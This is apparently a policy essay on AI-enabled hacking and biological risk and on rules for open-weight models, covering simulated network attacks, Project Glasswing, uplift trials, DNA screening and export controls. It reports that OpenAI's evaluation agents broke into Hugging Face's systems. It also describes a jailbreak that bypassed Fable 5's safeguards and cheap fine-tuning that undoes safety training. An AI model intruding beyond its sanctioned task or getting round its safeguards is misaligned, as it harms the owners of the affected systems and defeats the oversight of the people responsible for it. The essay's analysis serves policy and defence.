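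Finding vulnerabilities faster can even slow the installation of fixes, because administrators have more fixes to test. They had about 100 from Microsoft in a typical month of 2025 and more than 1,400 in October 2026.

### Simulated and real attacks

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a test later given to Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but The Decoder reports that a newer version succeeded in three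 of ten attempts.

These simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they can't show how well the model would do against a company that uses AI to watch its own network. The institute plans to add active defences. Its results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

A case from May is closer to real use. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that well-known cybercriminals were planning a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, but doesn't believe they used Gemini.

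The evidence is mostly stylistic. The script contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of code from a language model. That makes it likely that a model wrote the script, but it is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The type of flaw is some further evidence that a model found it. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and Google argues that language models are better at spotting such mistakes than fuzzers, which look for crashes.

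Google told the vendor and thinks this may have prevented the attack, so there is no damage to measure. The case still goes beyond anything the Cambridge researchers found on criminal forums, though it involved established criminal groups, which their study mostly left out.

Public counts do not show a surge of such attacks. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws under attack. In August, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck discussed its figures for the first half of the year on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). The number of catalogued flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited had not grown year over year. Rapid7, by contrast, found that attacks on severe new flaws doubled in 2025. All these counts omit undetected attacks and give a flaw that exposes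 one company the same weight as one that exposes a million.

### What early access to Mythos Preview achieved

Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could repair important software first. After the first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

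Mozilla was in an unusually good position because it controls its own code and can update most users automatically. Progress was much slower for the many open-source programs that depend on volunteers. Anthropic scans such programs itself, and Anthropic (2026) gives running totals for all its models. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
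| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%. The two percentages cover different levels of severity, but they provide no evidence that maintainers were catching up.

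Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies using the public model Claude Opus 4.7, mostly on their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main shortage is therefore of people who can check and change someone else's program.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about data that showed so many flaws and so few patches, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because they would help attackers before users had installed a patch. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the record.

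Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a more detailed critique by Garrity, who counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public register. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, and nobody has explained the difference. The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but that comparison is harsh because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as everything the models suggested, before anyone checked it. Many reports are also recent. Anthropic had added 4,613 of the register's 7,349 entries since September, and maintainers normally have 90 days to respond.

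Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to answer. He found 1,654 duplicates in the register. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review.

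It is also unclear how many attacks the patches prevented. If the 629 patched flaws were as likely to be attacked as the average flaw catalogued this year, the patches prevented attacks on only one or two of them. Anthropic focuses on serious flaws in widely used software, so the number may be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

Defenders also had little time before open-weight models began to catch up. In July, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed the same simulated network attack once.

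### How Hugging Face investigated its intruder

Mythos Preview's users had better tools than most attackers. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems with better tools than the company had to defend itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

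Investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first submitted the records to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The company estimates that this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

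By running the model in-house, Hugging Face also kept the intruder's data and the credentials it referred to inside the company. Trusted access to a hosted model would have avoided the refusals, but would still have meant sending this material to another company.

By May, Anthropic had launched a programme that lets verified security professionals work without some of the company's safeguards. Such a programme is of little use to a team that first hears of it during an attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

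Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that the intrusion had come from one of its model evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison argues that the episode is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

The episode proves that a defender may need an open-weight model in an emergency. But the net effect of publishing GLM-5.2 also depends on the attacks that criminals carried out with the same weights, which nobody has counted. A single investigation would tell us little about the total anyway, and Hugging Face had a reason to publicise this one because its business depends on open models.

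### Who gains in computer security

If a developer gave everyone a powerful hacking model on the same day, attackers would probably gain first. They need only one usable flaw and perhaps a few hours to exploit it, while defenders have to repair every important flaw and wait for users to install the patches. Early access can let organisations like Mozilla gain first instead, but it does much less for a volunteer with 45 reports to read.

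In the long run, the makers of well-maintained software probably gain most, while people who depend on abandoned or rarely updated software could be worse off. These are predictions, since the available figures cover only flaws, patches and simulated attacks, and nobody has yet measured whether AI has raised or lowered the number and cost of successful break-ins.

### Amodei's argument about biology

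In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that the balance is worse for defenders in biology than in computer security, because a contagious agent spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people very quickly. Even a good defence can't prevent the harm done before it starts. If cases double every five days, a 30-day delay in responding means 64 times as many cases.

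He also worries about who could attack. Building a biological weapon has required years of training, and people with that training usually have careers and a lot to lose. A capable model could give similar abilities to someone who wants to kill many people but could never have qualified as a biologist. He therefore worries most about removable safeguards in biology.

One reply is that biological attacks by groups without state backing have been rare and mostly ineffective. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument, giving a median death toll of zero, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons also support it. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food, but nobody died.

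The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, although an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. If the FBI was right, the case supports Amodei's view that expertise matters, but it also shows that an expert can want to carry out an attack.

This record is reassuring about the kinds of attack people have tried. It is a poor guide to the kind Amodei fears most, because neither the Oregon attack nor the anthrax letters used a disease that spreads easily from person to person. We can't estimate the chance of a deliberate epidemic by counting past ones, since there is no successful case.

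### Can a model teach laboratory skills?

Another reply to Amodei is that making a weapon takes practical skill, which nobody can download. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models can make up for a lack of this skill. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

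The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

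The trial mainly tested whether participants could complete the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result, roughly two and a half times the internet group's rate.

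The AI group did better on partial results. On one of the central tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six fewer days on average. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis. The interval includes no benefit, but it makes a threefold benefit unlikely.

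The models often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks, and participants struggled to get accurate ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence that the need for practical skill will stop attackers, because five people with little experience completed the central tasks with only the internet to guide them. However, they had a laboratory and did not have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, hide their work or make a weapon. A real attacker would have to do all three, but might also have more time, collaborators or scientific training. The trial did not measure how much a model helps a trained biologist.

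#### Tests on computers

The models were much more helpful when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

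The results of these two experiments are compatible, because someone who gets a good answer from a model still has to carry out the laboratory work carefully. The computer tests also suggest that people were using the models badly, so the benefit could grow with practice or better products even if the models did not improve. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, and the 5.2% figure should not be treated as an estimate for them.

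A laboratory trial also cannot measure how many more people would attempt an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If AI raises each group's chance to 1.4%, the total rises to 13.2%. If AI also doubles the number of groups that try, it rises to 24.6%. A modest improvement in skill could therefore increase the risk substantially if it also gave more people the confidence to try.

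### Detection, vaccines and screening

Earlier detection would weaken Amodei's argument more than almost anything else. If cases double every five days, acting ten days sooner means facing a quarter as many. HealthMap, an automated system that scans online reports, flagged an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 30 December 2019. Human experts at ProMED, a disease-reporting service, issued a more detailed warning the same evening, so the software made little difference. Most governments then took weeks to act. Researchers are also developing software that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in genetic material from sewage, but it works only where somebody collects and sequences samples.

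How much AI can speed up vaccine development depends on which steps are slow. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between, so a model that could design the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days.

Design is more of an obstacle for some other medicines. In 2025 James Zou's group at Stanford University and its collaborators reported that a team of AI agents had designed 92 small antibodies against the virus that causes Covid-19. In laboratory tests, two bound better to newer variants. This early research is promising but a long way from a treatment doctors could use in an outbreak.

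Screening DNA orders offers a separate point of control. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known threats and refuse a dangerous one, whether or not the customer had help from AI. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software often missed. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to remain harmful. The researchers never made the proteins, so they do not know how many would have worked.

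This is the closest biological equivalent to telling a software vendor about a flaw and waiting for the patch. But an update protects people only if DNA suppliers use it. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders they should have flagged. Screening was still voluntary in most countries in 2025.

Biology also differs from computer security in who the defenders are. Almost every organisation has computers to protect and may want a strong model to help. In biology, a limited number of laboratories, vaccine makers, DNA suppliers and health agencies protect everyone else, and an ordinary person can't use a downloaded model to make a vaccine. A limit on the most dangerous biological capabilities would therefore hinder defenders less than a similar limit on hacking capabilities, if those institutions kept their access.

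Legitimate scientists are probably gaining from AI in biology first, because they far outnumber attackers and already have laboratories. In a deliberate epidemic, however, the attacker would have a head start of weeks or months, which a better vaccine design would barely shorten. Defenders could still gain more than attackers in the end if governments paid for routine surveillance, enforced DNA screening and kept spare capacity to test and manufacture vaccines. Those measures depend more on money and organisation than on better models. The most serious gap in the evidence is how much AI helps people with scientific training, who face fewer obstacles than the novices in Hong's trial and might gain more from a 2026 model.

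## How different rules work when attackers ignore them

Rules can hinder an attacker who ignores them if he depends on someone who obeys them. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on AI regulation, compares this to drink-driving. American states set blood-alcohol limits for drivers and also license bars, and many hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar can still refuse to serve a driver who ignores the limit.

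The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recommends that regulators and prosecutors focus on "conduct, not code". That would mean relying mainly on laws against harmful use, which are the easiest for criminals to ignore. The rules in the table apply instead to developers, dealers, hosts and suppliers. The delays are rough judgements based on training costs, how far open models lag behind closed ones and how easily copies spread.

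| Rule | Who must comply | What a determined attacker does next | Delay | What defenders and ordinary users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence for publishing weights | Developers, and anyone who republishes a model | Uses older, foreign or stolen weights | Weeks or months if one country acts alone, possibly years if all leading publishers comply | Private use, research on the weights, cheap alternatives to closed services |
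| Mandatory testing before release | Developers | Uses a model that passed or that nobody tested | The length of the test, or much longer if the model fails | Some time, and some harmless models that fail by mistake |
| Chip controls | Chip makers, dealers and data centres | Smuggles or rents chips, or downloads a finished model | Months or years for training, almost none for running a downloaded model | Chips for legitimate firms in restricted countries |
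| Trusted access before wider release | The developer and its vetted users | Steals a login or waits | The length of the head start | Early use, for everyone who is not on the list |
| Duties on hosts and platforms | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | Finds another copy or another host | Perhaps hours for an expert, longer for a casual user | Privacy, and models that hosts remove by mistake |
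| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Looks for a supplier that does not screen | Potentially years, if nearly all suppliers comply | A little time and privacy for biologists |

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that attackers will get round any single point of control and recommends several layers. If three independent controls each stopped half of all attackers, only one attacker in eight would get past all three. Real controls are not independent, because a group with money and skill is more likely to get past each of them. Layers therefore add the most protection against individuals and the least against states.

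### Licences for publishing weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that the rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the strongest published one. The rule was meant to keep closed American models out of foreign hands, but a developer could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. The government never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new chip rule removed it on 19 November 2026.

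Whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights depends on what it bans. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) asks what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council lists awkward cases, such as an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up that improves one, and a modified version hosted in Europe. All of these arise from a ban on using models that are already public. A licence for first publication is easier to enforce, because it applies to one developer with a known address, and nobody else has the files before publication.

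In the United States, a licence could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. American courts faced a similar question over encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them.

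The Supreme Court applied these protections to film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban in court, where a judge had to rule promptly. A licensing office for weights could work in the same way, with published criteria, a deadline and the burden of proof on the government. However, a difficult biological evaluation might not finish before the deadline.

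### Testing before release

A testing rule makes developers find out what a model can do while they can still withhold it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't mean they should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. The European Union already takes roughly this approach. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including open-weight ones. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose such a risk. Developers do not need official approval before they publish a model.

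That threshold misses some capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, was trained with less than half that much compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then about three and a half years after the original, a developer could reproduce even a model of Grok 4's size without reaching the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or add a capability test.

The United States relies on companies' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for them to work with the government on releasing their most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

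An open-weight model needs a wider safety margin than a closed one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but the company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way. Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on capability for open releases. They add that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, so a testing law passed today would have no agreed pass mark.

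False alarms also matter, because most models are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 100 models a year and five are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the others would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2% would cut the number of harmless models blocked to about two. A cheap first test could clear most models, and examiners could save the expensive tests for the rest.

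A developer whose model fails could offer it only as a monitored service, or wait until an equally capable open model exists. It could also try to remove the dangerous ability and submit the model again, but that works only if users can't easily restore the ability.

### Building protection into the weights

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their knowledge in their initial training, and that removing it afterwards is hard. Filtering leaves an attacker less to find than refusals do, because refusals only hide what the model knows.

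In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. They searched the documents for terms connected with biological threats, then had a small language model check the suspicious ones before removing any. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects than the unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated tests.

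O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, while safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

However, the attack was cheap. By the formula C = 6ND, it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than nine hours on one H100. That costs $17 at the rent assumed earlier, less than an attacker would spend collecting suitable text. The experiment is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than other safeguards, but it does not show that filtering would withstand a group with a million dollars.

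A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. This may be partly because web search accounted for much of the improvement in Wallace and colleagues' biology tests.

Other tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but the model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Boyi Wei and colleagues studied Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training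 data. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts better when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they target a niche topic or a habit such as rudeness. Removing a whole field also removes harmless knowledge, and O'Brien's filter discarded many harmless documents. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders read the same material. Moonshot's filtered K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability on the company's own test.

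In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that the next copy learns less from the same fine-tuning. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that these safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them.

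According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering burdensome enough. Raising the cost of tampering from $100 to $1 million would stop nearly all individuals from removing the safeguards themselves. But one group can remove them and share the modified model with everyone, so the safeguards have to withstand the most capable person willing to share, not just the average criminal.

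### Chips after a model is public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The files are no longer a chokepoint. However, large models still need expensive hardware, which most people who want to run them have to buy or rent from a business.

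The American chip rule of November 2026 shows how a government can use such businesses. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The supplier has to ask about the data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

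The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier, 750 chips would take just over two years to repeat GPT-4's original training run, but only about 29 days with methods three years newer. They could also run about 31 copies of Kimi K3 at once, at 24 chips each. The rule therefore obstructs a Chinese company that wants to train at the frontier, but does very little to stop anyone from running a finished model. It also doesn't cover a criminal group in a country that is not on the list.

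### Duties on hosts

Model-sharing sites and cloud companies can do more about people who run finished models. A law could require a sharing site to check uploads against known illegal models and to act quickly on reports. It could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large servers. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers sanctions possible.

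The two duties would affect different models. Removing a small model from a sharing site mainly affects casual users who have not yet downloaded it. A criminal group that wants to run Kimi K3 has to rent or buy several servers, so identity checks at cloud companies could be a greater obstacle than removing the file. Identity checks are also less intrusive than reading what customers type, which would take away the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to run their own models.

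### Trusted access

When a developer gives a model to vetted users first, everyone else, including attackers, has to wait. In Project Glasswing, this head start helped well-staffed companies far more than volunteer maintainers, who could not keep up with the reports.

Model weights can leak even when a developer shares them only with trusted users. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. If each trusted organisation had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, a scheme with 50 members would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak that year, and a scheme with 200 members about 87%. A developer can cut off a stolen login to a hosted service, as Anthropic did in April 2026, but Meta could not retrieve its weights. Hosted access is therefore safer for large schemes, although it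 doesn't help a company that needs to keep its data in-house.

Somebody also has to choose the members. In June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as accepting extensive safety tests but disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers". A company has its own reasons to favour large customers. A neutral body with published criteria and a right of appeal would partly address both problems. It could also admit foreign hospitals and small software projects, which neither a government nor a company has much reason to prioritise.

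### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government had become involved in these choices earlier that month by sending an order to Anthropic. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The safeguards passed questions on hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. Mondaq reports that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

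The concern was a jailbreak. An American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing attacks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified the company as Amazon and that Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the concern.

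Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. The government then retreated in stages:

- On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.
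- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved institutions.

Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks in the models and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Neither side disclosed what Anthropic had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the jailbreak still worked.

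Mondaq explains that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The government had not previously treated access to a model on a company's own servers as an export. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

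This order cut off every attacker's access to the models within a day, though no attacker had to obey it. That is strong evidence that a rule can work through a developer, but this one worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

The order was also imprecise, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a jailbreak. Suppose the models had a million users, 600,000 of them foreign. Suppose also that 100 users, 80 of them foreign, wanted to use the jailbreak for crime. Perfect enforcement of the licence rule would have excluded 80 criminals and 599,920 other people, and left 20 American criminals with access. The actual suspension would have excluded all 100 criminals and 999,900 other people. Fixing the jailbreak would have hindered all 100 criminals and hardly anyone else.

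The government could have narrowed its restrictions by exempting foreigners inside the country. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally did this in its controls on emerging technology, to avoid disrupting American businesses. The letter could also have described the flaw and set a deadline for repairing it. A short suspension might still have been sensible if the flaw gave any user the full abilities of Mythos 5, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

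The benefit was probably small. Criminals could still use Anthropic's other models, and in mid-June Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which American government evaluators thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Even if no substitute had existed, a 19-day suspension would have prevented only two or three attacks in the earlier example, where a model causes four extra attacks a month. But customers around the world lost access, without warning, to a tool they had paid for.

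### Orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders works no matter where an attacker got advice, so it is the rule least affected by the dispute over open weights. Its weakness is incomplete coverage. Almost all the suppliers in the MIT test filled orders they should have flagged.

If 90% of DNA suppliers screened orders reliably, an attacker who chose one at random would succeed 10% of the time. If he could try ten suppliers, his chance would rise to 65%. But if every supplier reported refused orders to the police, he would probably get only one attempt. A law should therefore require reporting as well as screening. It should also apply to companies that sell machines for making DNA.

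The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, recommends screening DNA orders globally. Honest biologists would lose some time and have to prove who they are. Badly written controls can do more harm than that. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

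### Models published in other countries

A national rule against publishing weights delays attackers only until someone abroad publishes an equivalent model. If an American company withheld a model as capable as GLM-5.3, attackers could download GLM-5.3 the same day. An American licensing requirement would make a large difference only for models well ahead of China's, and the American companies with such models mostly keep them closed already. The requirement would still protect against one of those companies deciding to publish its weights.

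Banning Americans from using Chinese models would achieve even less. The ban wouldn't affect criminals in other countries, and criminals in the United States could ignore it, but a company in Hugging Face's position would lose a tool it needed. The slogan about outlaws fits this kind of restriction best.

China could restrict its own developers' releases and has begun to create the legal means to do so. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to China's list of controlled exports on 16 October 2026. It would ban 14 of these exports and require licences for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, before the list became final.

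The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least two trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, or rank among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson gave misuse by non-state actors as one reason for the controls. But the draft excludes open-source technology that is already public and promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. If officials approve every open release automatically, the controls won't delay attackers' access to the models. Officials could later use the same system to require a safety test before approval.

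An international testing agreement would need at least the United States and China, because the strongest models come from those two countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call the management of open-weight misuse "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders. Their agenda has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from American and Chinese AI companies, but it covers research priorities and does not bind any government.

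The governments would have to agree on which capabilities trigger a test and which results prevent publication. Testers would need to fine-tune the model as an attacker might, which normally requires the weights. Few companies would send those to a rival's government. A national institute could instead run the tests on the developer's own machines with foreign observers present, and keep the questions secret from the developer. Each government would also have to trust the others with the questions on biological weapons.

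The developer could give the examiners a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone could then check that the published model was the one that passed. The agreement would also need a minimum period between notice and publication. British and American institutes managed to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but Moonshot did so only 11 days after launching the model.

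A government that allowed the release of a model that had failed its tests would have to face some consequence, such as losing access to chips or shared tests. Secret training would be a smaller problem for this agreement than for a treaty that limits development, because a model has to be made public before strangers can download it. The agreement would do nothing about a state that trained a dangerous model but didn't release it.

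### What restrictions cost

Critics of restricting open models worry that it would concentrate power in a few companies and the governments that supervise them. The Cato Institute, a think tank, argues that limits on open models threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Start-ups also depend on open models. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

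A narrow rule would avoid much of this harm. Most start-ups do not need a model that can attack a company network, and a capability test would leave older and weaker open models available. But if testing cost $1 million for every model, it would add about 15% to gpt-oss's estimated training cost and only 0.14% to the cost of a model that took $700 million to train. Unless governments paid for the tests, the rule would favour the largest companies even if they had no part in writing it.

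Dependence on a few providers is harder to address. At a G7 lunch in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies as well as its allies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. Days earlier, the United States had done that to Fable 5. Using several suppliers protects customers if one company fails, but in the same month OpenAI limited its new model under pressure from the same government. A hospital in Paris with two American suppliers is therefore less independent than it looks. An open-weight model on its own servers would keep working, even if it were a year old.

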